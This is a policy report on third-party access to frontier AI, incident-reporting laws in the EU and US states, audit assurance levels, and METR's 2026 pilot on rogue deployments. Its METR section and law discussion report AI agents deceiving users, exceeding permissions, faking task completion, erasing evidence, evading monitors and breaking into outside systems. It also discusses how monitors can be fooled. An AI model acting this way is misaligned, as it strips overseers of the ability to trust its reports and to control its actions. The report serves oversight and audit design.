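In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) propose a common set of access levels. They wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. Google supported the project. The framework covers private evaluators of closed models but not regulators.

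The levels, AL1 to AL3, correspond to black-, grey- and white-box access, except that AL2 can include permission to retrain the model. Evaluators also get basic documentation at AL1 and fuller accounts of training and safety measures at AL2. At AL3, they get the training data and comprehensive records, including the developer's internal test findings.

Linking document access to model access doesn't suit every audit, since an auditor checking who approved a release doesn't need the weights. Hurel and colleagues also list separate kinds of access, such as access to training data or computing equipment. A developer could use that list to grant only what each audit needs.

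The framework rates the security risks of each kind of access as low, medium or high. Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous, because an intruder could remove safeguards or install a hidden weakness. Asking the model questions is among the least dangerous, though someone who asks enough of them can use the answers to train a copy of it. The ratings are based on published research, known incidents and expert opinion, and the framework describes them as indicative.

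Developers and evaluators can reduce these risks in several ways.

- Evaluators can work in a secure room at the developer's offices, with full access to the weights but no means of taking them away. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites.
- A developer can lend evaluators computers that it manages, so that it can block copying and cut off access when the work ends.
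- Evaluators can build their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. This protects the weights, but the developer may see the tests.
- Secure computation can protect both sides. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator normally can't read. The developer could load its model there and the evaluator its questions, and only the agreed results would come out. Such hardware has had security flaws of its own.

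Hurel and colleagues also want passwords that expire automatically, background checks on evaluators, a review of evaluators' security before they get access, and a duty to report breaches. These precautions are sensible, and some address the kinds of mistakes METR made. But the framework recommends that developers log evaluators' sessions and review their questions, which would expose the secret tests that Bucknall and colleagues want to protect. An independent party could keep the logs and open them only if someone suspected theft.

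*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* classifies investigations by what the investigator can access, regardless of who employs them. The table below classifies audits the same way. For each question, it lists the minimum access that could produce a useful answer, though a more confident answer would often require more access.

| Audit question | Minimum access | Main weakness of the answer |
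|---|---|---|
| Can customers get dangerous help from the product? | Black-box access to the released version | Testers may not find the input that works |
| What could the model do without its safeguards? | Black-box access to a version without them | The model may underperform |
| Is the model hiding an ability? | Permission to retrain it, with correct answers from the same test | Retraining can also improve an honest model |
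| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Black-box access with control over the prompt format; weights and training data may help | No method has proved reliable |
| Did the developer test the version it released? | Version numbers and test records | Someone must check that the numbers are genuine |
| Where did a bad habit come from? | Training data and training records | Several causes may fit |
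| What did an AI agent do during an incident? | Logs of its actions and instructions | The logs may be incomplete |
| Who could have stopped a release? | Internal documents and staff interviews | Staff may be reluctant to talk |

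## Laws that require developers to report AI incidents, 2025 to 2026

Until August 2025, no law in the EU or the United States specifically required developers of frontier models to report incidents to a government. The EU's requirement took effect that month, and California's took effect in January 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

The common source of the three state laws is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it to largely match California's law, and they made the changes in March 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*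 (2026). The definition of a "critical safety incident" is almost identical in AGORA's unofficial copy of the California law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
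|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | As in California, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Theft of or tampering with weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; certain deception of the developer | As in California | As in California |
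| When the clock starts | Developer learns that its model was involved | Developer discovers the incident | Developer determines that an incident occurred, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief | Developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| Deadline | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
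| Recipient | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases go to a suitable authority, such as the police | New office in the Department of Financial Services; urgent cases as in California | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general; urgent cases as in California |
| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt | Exempt |
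| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

Law firms disagree about when the Illinois reporting duty starts. Cooley gives 1 January 2028 as the effective date of the whole law. Latham & Watkins gives 1 January 2027, with some duties starting a year later. The law's text supports the earlier date for incident reports, because it postpones the published safety framework and the yearly outside audit to 2028 but not incident reporting.

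Under the state laws, every developer above the computing threshold must report incidents, but only a "large" developer, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, can be fined for not reporting. Even for a large developer, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The European maximum is a more serious threat, since a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million.

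### Europe's graded deadlines

The AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents, and to report them, along with possible remedies, without undue delay. The Act does not specify a number of days, so the deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, so it must show in some other way that it reports incidents without undue delay.

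The Code sets the deadline for the first report by the type of harm.

- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights to the outside.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

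Treating a power cut as more urgent than a death makes more sense if the purpose is to contain damage, since a disruption can spread while officials wait. It can also take a while to establish that a chatbot contributed to someone's death. A developer must report the harm if it reasonably suspects that its model caused it.

The developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, then send a final report within 60 days. Under the Code, these reports should cover the chain of events, the underlying cause and the developer's response.

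The American reports contain much less information. California's form has four items: the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, whereas a nuclear plant must keep its regulator up to date. A state could therefore receive two sentences about a serious loss of control and never learn the cause. New York can fix this without a new law, because the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the state's new office write rules requiring more information after an incident.

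### Harm and near misses

If someone steals a frontier model's weights and nobody has been hurt yet, a developer that signed the European Code has five days to report the theft. The three state laws require a report of stolen weights only when the theft results in death or bodily injury. By then a report is of limited use, since nobody can recall copies that have already spread.

If a model acting without human supervision attacked a hospital company's computers and caused $200 million of damage but injured no one, the incident probably wouldn't be reportable under the state laws either. Those laws count harm from a "catastrophic risk", which they define as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also come from a weapon, crime or loss of control that fits one of three descriptions.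 A regulator could argue that a smaller loss counts if the same risk might have caused far more damage, but a company's lawyers would probably reply that the catastrophe never happened.

SB 53's definition of an incident is narrower than the California legislature's aims. The legislature found in the bill that timely reports would help the government respond if dangerous new abilities emerged in frontier models. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a system for tracking "severe or high-risk events". But the definition excludes a new ability that hasn't yet caused any harm, unless the model also deceives its developer.

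New York's original bill would have covered more incidents. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it included events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as unauthorised access to the weights or a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection was reasonable for models acting on their own, because AI agents constantly take small steps that no user specifically requested. Unauthorised access to weights is much easier to define, and lawmakers could have kept it when they narrowed the rest. They also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the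 RAISE Act*.

The European definition also depends mainly on actual harm, apart from the Code's rule on cybersecurity breaches. Under the Code, a developer's report of a serious incident should include, as background, any related near misses that its monitoring has found, but near misses do not have to be reported on their own.

### Incidents inside the company

The laws in all three states cover incidents that happen before release. Under these laws, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to an outsider, and it must publish a transparency report at that point. But the definition of an incident doesn't mention deployment, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes development, storage and use. A developer must report a death caused by a model that only its employees can use.

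It is unclear whether a model still in training counts as a "frontier model", defined as one that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. On a strict reading, a checkpoint saved early in a training run might not qualify, even though the company already counts as a frontier developer because it intends to pass the threshold. A regulator would probably resist that reading, but lawyers could dispute the point if an incident occurred early in training.

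The AI Act is less clear about internal use. Its duties mostly apply to models that a developer places on the EU market, and lawyers dispute how far they extend to other models. This matters most for models that a company uses internally for months before release, or never releases.

### Deception and the exception for tests

Deception is the only type of critical safety incident in the state laws that doesn't require actual harm. To qualify, a model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

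A coding agent might switch off part of a company's logging during ordinary work and then tell an engineer that the logs are complete. This would probably meet the first three elements. The developer has a lot of room to argue that it doesn't meet the fourth, because it can describe the event as a one-off mistake by a model too weak to cause a catastrophe. Whether the incident is reported to the state may depend on how the company's own staff judge the model's intentions and abilities.

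The law also doesn't cover some deception. GPT-4 once told a TaskRabbit worker that it had poor eyesight. A similar lie today wouldn't count as this kind of incident, even if the model told it during ordinary use, because it would deceive an outsider rather than the developer.

The exception for tests is useful because evaluators deliberately try to elicit deception, and a developer that had to report every instance might run fewer such tests. The exception covers only tests designed for that purpose. If a developer tests a model's hacking skills and the model secretly edits the logs, the event could still be reportable. The exception also applies only to deception, so a test that got out of control and killed or injured someone would count under other parts of the definition.

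However, if an agent breaks into another company's systems during a test without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone, the incident may fall outside all four types. This gap became important in the summer of 2026. The law treats a model's deception of its developer as a warning sign, but not its escape from a test.

### Fifteen days or 72 hours

California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of "discovering" it. Governor Hochul wanted the same rule in New York's RAISE Act, but legislative leaders secured a 72-hour deadline that starts when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). This was one of the few parts of the act they strengthened during the negotiations.

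When the reporting period starts may matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose monitoring software flags an agent on Monday, engineers find strong evidence of deception on Wednesday, and a formal investigation confirms it three weeks later. In New York and Illinois, the developer would have to report the incident by Saturday. In California, it could argue that it discovered the incident only when the investigation ended, and take another 15 days to report it.

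The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) is ambiguous about when the 72-hour reporting period starts. The period runs from a determination that an incident has occurred "or" from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. A developer might claim that it can wait for the determination, though this would defeat the purpose of the second trigger. Illinois avoids the problem by using only reasonable belief.

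As in older industries, all of these deadlines run from when someone notices the problem, so a short deadline doesn't speed up reporting by a developer that doesn't read its logs. The state laws address this only indirectly, by requiring large developers to publish how they identify incidents and to follow those procedures.

### Reports without an incident

Every three months, whether or not an incident has occurred, large developers must send the states a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries regularly inform officials about models the public can't see, and may help them notice a growing danger before anyone is hurt.

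The quarterly reporting requirements are weaker than they sound because the state receives only a summary of each risk assessment. A developer that assessed nothing during the quarter may have nothing to send. It must still publish a framework explaining how it assesses these risks, and it can be fined for not following it. In California, a developer can switch to another "reasonable" schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing, while in New York the state's office must agree to the change.

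When they release a model, large developers must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

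New York and Illinois require large developers to file the names of their main owners and of three people whom officials can contact. They also charge the developers for the cost of running the system, much as the NRC charges nuclear plants. These fees fund the new offices, but neither law requires the offices to employ a set number of technical experts.

### What regulators publish and whom they tell

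By late 2026, none of the three states had reached the deadline for its agency to report on incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services must start producing reports from 1 January 2027, New York's office must start a year later, and the Illinois agency must produce its first by 1 January 2029. The AI Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish regular figures.

The state reports will contain anonymised, combined information and leave out anything that might expose trade secrets or weaken security. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to remove nearly every detail that would help a competitor avoid a similar failure. A total of zero incidents could mean that nothing serious happened, that serious events fell outside the definition, or that developers didn't report them.

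Members of the public can report incidents through the same channels as developers in all three states. Officials must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's reports is optional. A state report would be more informative if it gave the number of reports from each group, since a large difference might suggest that developers were missing incidents or withholding them.

Journalists and researchers can't get the original reports through records requests. California officials can share them with legislators and the governor, but may first redact information that companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). As with INPO's unpublished ratings of nuclear plants, secrecy may encourage frankness, but outsiders will find it hard to check whether anyone acted on a warning.

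Regulators have different powers to warn one another. California can pass reports to its legislature and governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", and Illinois has a similar list. Neither law mentions other states or foreign governments, so it isn't clear that California could warn New York about an incident. New York's office can share reports at its discretion with "other governmental entities", which seems broad enough to include California or the EU.

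The EU can exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if it has a confidentiality agreement with them. American regulators could then learn of a theft of model weights that a developer reported to the EU but that no US state required it to report. But these laws do not require any regulator to pass on an urgent warning, so a developer that wants one government to alert another may have to ask.

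### Employees who report their employer

Protecting employees matters most when the company decides that an event doesn't qualify as a reportable incident. California forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must meet a demanding standard, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

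The special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and sees something alarming may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The special protection also doesn't mention contractors or outside evaluators, who may see as much as employees do.

Large developers in California must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must give the person who reports a monthly update and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter, except with any officer or director whom the report accuses. California's SB 53 already has this channel in nearly the same words as the Illinois law, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents it as an Illinois improvement on California's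 approach.

The Illinois General Assembly amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the new AI law. Unlike other parts of the act, the new clause doesn't specify whom the employee must tell, such as a government agency or a supervisor. It might therefore cover someone who goes to a newspaper, though a court could read it more narrowly.

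The Illinois law also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts employees' reports from freedom of information requests if they were "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Section 30 covers how the law relates to other legal duties. Other exemptions may still protect an employee's identity, but it would be safer for lawmakers to correct the section number before an employee needs this exemption.

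New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects contractors and self-employed workers as well as employees. An outside evaluator who found that a developer had hidden a serious incident would therefore have a better claim to protection in the EU than under California's special rules.

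### One incident and four governments

Developers object that these laws overlap. A company that offers one model worldwide might have to report the same event to four governments while its engineers are still trying to contain it. Its lawyers would have to apply two quite different definitions and meet several deadlines. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed the European Code or a testing agreement with the US government.

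*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the federal administration's efforts to replace a "fragmented patchwork" of state laws with federal legislation. Members of Congress have proposed their own federal law, the FRONTIER Act.

The objection isn't very strong when applied to the three states' laws. Their definitions match, and a company that sent all three states the same short report within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred would meet every ordinary deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the laws have in effect created a national standard. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, although it would have preferred federal rules. Companies that suffer a cyberattack have more reason to complain, because they face far more overlapping rules.

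The overlap with Europe is harder to dismiss, because a developer can't send the same report everywhere. But the two systems also cover different incidents. The European Code covers the theft of weights even if nobody has been hurt yet, while the American laws can cover a model that deceives its developer without causing harm. If governments accepted compliance with either system as enough, they would lose one of those warnings. A common definition that included both kinds of incident would save lawyers' time and keep both warnings.

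California and New York may each let a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of their own if the federal rule is at least as strict. New York would still require a copy of every incident report. Illinois adds the condition that the federal system must also require equally strict outside audits. Congress hasn't yet created a reporting duty for frontier developers, so these provisions currently save developers little work.

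The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill from February 2026, would have accepted a developer's agreement to follow EU safety rules, or a suitable agreement with a federal agency, in place of the state's own requirements. It would also have shielded developers that met those requirements from liability for critical harm they hadn't caused intentionally or recklessly. Lawmakers can accept such agreements to reduce duplicate paperwork without giving developers that protection.

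SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a classified testing agreement barred the developer from disclosing an incident, California might never receive a report, even though federal officials already knew about it.

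## The first full audit designs and a four-company pilot, January to May 2026

Illinois will require large developers to have an outside audit every year from 2028, but at the start of 2026 nobody had carried out a full audit of a frontier AI company or settled what one should include. Brundage and colleagues published a design that January. Not all of the paper's 48 authors endorse every claim in it, and some work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might carry out such audits. In May, METR published the results of a pilot at four companies, the closest anyone had come to testing such a design.

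### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an auditor can be right about one model and still give a false picture of the company that made it.

- The auditor examines the public product, while employees use another version of the model with broader permissions.
- Someone changes the system after the audit, for instance by loosening a filter or giving the model a new tool.
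- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm when it works for hours as an agent with access to other software.
- The company protects its public service well but leaves the model's weights exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards.

They therefore want auditors to examine the company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions, as well as its models. If the company can't explain what some of its computers were doing, it may have trained or used a model that the auditors don't know about. Interviews may reveal that staff cut corners in ways no document mentions.

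The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting important files; information security failures, including theft of weights; and harm from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI don't cover the last kind, so an auditor who checked only for compliance with those laws would miss it.

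Brundage and colleagues tested their list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. The list covered all of them except incidents that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or didn't cause very serious harm. This is good evidence that the list fits the harms people have already noticed, but it can't show that the list covers catastrophes that haven't happened yet. Brundage and colleagues also deliberately left out gradual changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

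### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors can check | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, with reasoning text and the option to switch off filters; some internal documents and key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Most of what the company says, including which systems exist |
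| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use and past incidents; staff from several departments | Whether the company's own test results hold up when repeated; whether staff follow its policies in the areas examined | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Weights of all models; training data and detailed logs; any system, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
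| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, plus records that reveal tampering and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography |

They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In their view, AAL-1 was already achievable, and METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk was one of the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors agreed on methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

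AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with heavy investment. Brundage and colleagues call both dates uncertain. The idea for AAL-4 comes partly from arms control. If the United States and China agreed on safety rules for AI, each would want proof that held up even if the other tried to cheat.

The main obstacle to both levels is that auditors would have to know they had seen everything important. An employee can switch off a safety feature in moments or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. To rule out hidden models, auditors would need to account for nearly all the company's computing, which is technically difficult. They would also have to keep checking, because a company can change its systems after passing an audit.

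The evidence that would convince a sceptic is often what the company most needs to keep secret. One possible solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. A developer might use one to prove that the model it runs is the one the auditors approved. These proofs still take too much computing power to be practical for frontier models. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried evaluations in secure enclaves, but only on small systems that no customer uses.

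### One claim at four levels

Suppose a developer claims that monitoring software checks every internal use of its newest model. Brundage and colleagues don't work through this claim, but one can use their account of the levels to sketch how auditors might test it.

In a three-week audit at AAL-1, auditors would try several versions of the model, read the monitoring policy and interview the person in charge of it. They might notice that the policy exempts the research team. But they would rely on the company to tell them where the model runs. If they found nothing wrong, they could say only that what they saw was consistent with the claim.

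At AAL-2, auditors would have months to compare samples of the model's logs with the monitor's records and to ask engineers what they do when they need to run an experiment in a hurry. If the company listed 500 internal tools that use the model, and ten of them bypassed the monitor, auditors who picked 50 at random would have about a one-in-three chance of missing all ten. The sample also couldn't include any tool that the company had left off the list.

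Auditors at AAL-3 could start from the company's computers instead of its list. They would look for computing that the monitor's records didn't explain and would have the authority to investigate it. Software would alert them when staff connected the model to something new. They might still miss an unmonitored copy of the model if someone had tampered with the records or the equipment that produced them.

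At AAL-4, auditors would plan for that kind of tampering. Special hardware would show whether anyone had altered the records, separate teams would inspect data centres without warning, and employees could earn a reward for revealing hidden computing. Even if these checks confirmed that the monitor watches every use of the model, auditors would still need to test how much misbehaviour it catches.

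The word "every" makes this claim very hard to verify. A developer could claim only that the software monitors all agents with permission to change its training code. Auditors could check this narrower claim much sooner, and it might cover the most dangerous uses.

### When a conclusion expires

If an engineer connects the model to an unmonitored tool the day after the audit ends, the auditors' conclusion is wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list details such as the model version and its safety settings. If one of these changed in a way that mattered, the certificate would automatically lapse or drop to a lower status until someone reviewed the change. Companies would tell auditors about planned changes in advance.

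How often auditors check something would depend on how fast it changes. They might examine a company's decision-making and safety culture once or twice a year, and review a training run, release or serious incident when it happened. Software would monitor settings that can change at any moment. At AAL-2 this monitoring would be limited, but auditors would at least confirm that the model they tested is the one in use.

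No one has agreed on which changes to a model should cancel its certificate. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be to matter, but AI auditors have no equivalent. A certificate might last only a few days if every small update cancelled it, but a looser rule could leave it valid after a change that made the model dangerous. Researchers have ways to detect from outside that a developer has altered a model's weights, but they have hardly studied whether these methods would also reveal a new filter or a change to the model's standing instructions.

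### Auditors who work for the company

A company's own staff could do some of this checking. Internal auditors test whether a company's controls work and report to the board instead of to the managers who run those controls. The profession dates from the 1930s, and listed companies and financial firms now normally have internal auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to frontier developers and finds little evidence that anyone currently provides such assurance about how they are run.

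Internal auditors could examine the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and logs), or the company's governance, including who can stop a release. Tests of a model give the most direct evidence of dangerous abilities, but they are the most expensive, cause the most delay and go out of date fastest. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly test could be three releases out of date. Governance audits cost less and stay valid longer, but they reveal little about what a model can do.

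Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team, with a permanent chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists when needed. The chief auditor could keep the most sensitive information among a few people and still get expert help. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice already have a reason to consider this, because they must make someone responsible for assuring the board that they manage serious risks adequately, and the Code lets them choose who.

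In the monitoring example, internal auditors could keep the list of tools up to date and test each new tool when it appeared. Outside auditors could then check a sample of that work instead of doing all of it themselves, which would save time and expose fewer secrets. Internal auditors might also spot a problem months before the next outside audit.

But internal auditors can't replace outside auditors. Brundage and colleagues consider internal auditors too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance on their own. A board that receives a bad report may want to release the model as much as the managers do, and it can keep the report private. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that independence may be especially hard to protect at a fast-moving company whose founders are still in charge.

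### METR's pilot

METR began its pilot in February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot looked at one danger, a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents inside a company run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May, covers 16 February to 16 March. The pilot had five steps.

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning text.
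2. Each company supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was improving.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish.
5. METR wrote a public report on all four. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR made minor changes in response to their comments.

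METR then asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. To judge their means, it used six sets of standard tests and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. METR found them much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

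Most of the evidence about motive came from real misbehaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent* counts 44 incidents in the report in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* describes an internal OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to use certain software, then added code to erase the evidence. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

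The incidents show that this behaviour happened in real work as well as in contrived tests, but they can't show how common it was. METR collected them from public documents, its own tests and private reports from the companies. A company that monitored its agents closely and was frank with METR would have reported more incidents than one that did neither.

As for opportunity, the companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality, and agents might be able to disable or fool them. METR drew partly on David Rein's three weeks of testing at Anthropic, which had begun as a separate project. Rein played a misbehaving AI and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also had access to his notes.

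The most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which gave monitors something like Rein's notes to read. METR therefore concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what he had done. It tested this by running models without their written reasoning on four benchmarks, and it also relied on the companies' accounts of how they had designed and trained the models. The conclusion would be weaker if a company's account was wrong, or if a later model could plan without writing anything down.

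METR judged that agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

### How the pilot compares with the audit design

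METR assessed whole companies, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, but it covered only one danger from their four kinds of risk. It also formed its own view of that danger instead of checking each company against a standard, so strictly speaking the pilot wasn't an audit. METR (2026) had come closer to an audit in March, when it reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model. That review tested a company's stated argument, but it covered only one developer.

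The pilot fits best at AAL-1, with some features of AAL-2. METR tested the models itself but depended on the companies for much of what it knew about their internal use. Rein's work went deeper because he could try out the controls instead of reading about them, but he did it at only one of the four companies. Evidence like this can show gaps in a monitor, but it can't establish that the monitor covers every internal use.

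The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, it left out nothing else important to its conclusions. That is more useful than silence about redactions, but METR judged what was important and calls that judgement subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note.

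METR also let companies leave the pilot without anyone finding out, at any time before they approved the use of their information. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. METR's offer had nearly the opposite effect. Readers can't know whether another company joined and then left, and any company with something alarming to hide could easily have done so.

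METR made these concessions because the companies were volunteers and nobody had run an assessment like this before. It acknowledges that it depends on good working relationships with developers. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Customers choosing between developers, or regulators deciding which one to inspect first, would want those comparisons most.

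Money was less of a problem. METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditors, a condition METR already meets.

The pilot gave METR more editorial freedom than its earlier agreements, some of which had required a company's approval before publication. Other engagements didn't necessarily offer the same freedom. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review for METR, although it redacted nothing.

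METR's findings were nine weeks old when it published them. The title gave the dates, and METR warned that the risk was growing, but the process included no way to tell readers when a company introduced a more capable model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months later, anyone still relying on the spring assessment was using evidence about older models.

### Cost, false comfort and box-ticking

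Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. Cost is a weak reason for large developers to refuse an audit, because even a $5 million audit would take less than 1% of the annual revenue of any developer that the state laws count as large.

Finding enough qualified people may be harder than finding the money. An audit also takes the company's safety staff away from other work. Brundage and colleagues suggest automating some checks and training academic researchers to help with audits. They also want all frontier developers to take part, because a company that accepts the cost and delay of an audit could otherwise fall behind one that doesn't.

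A more serious worry is that people will trust an audit too much. Many people believe a financial audit guarantees there was no fraud, though auditors promise much less. An AI company that passed a three-week test of one product could likewise advertise itself as "audited". Brundage and colleagues reply that each report should state its assurance level, its scope and what the auditors left out. This would help an insurer who reads the report, but probably not a customer who sees only the advertisement. They also warn that giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits would make matters worse.

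Audits can also turn into box-ticking. If auditors always counted the share of internal tools with a monitor, a company could improve its score by adding monitors to dozens of harmless tools and leaving out the one that mattered. Written standards may take years to update, while AI changes within months. Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals of an audit fixed but let auditors choose their methods and widen their inquiry when they find something unexpected. They acknowledge that too much freedom would let companies shop around for a lenient auditor. To guard against this, the PCAOB-style body they propose could have a second team repeat an audit, but giving it real powers would probably require new laws.

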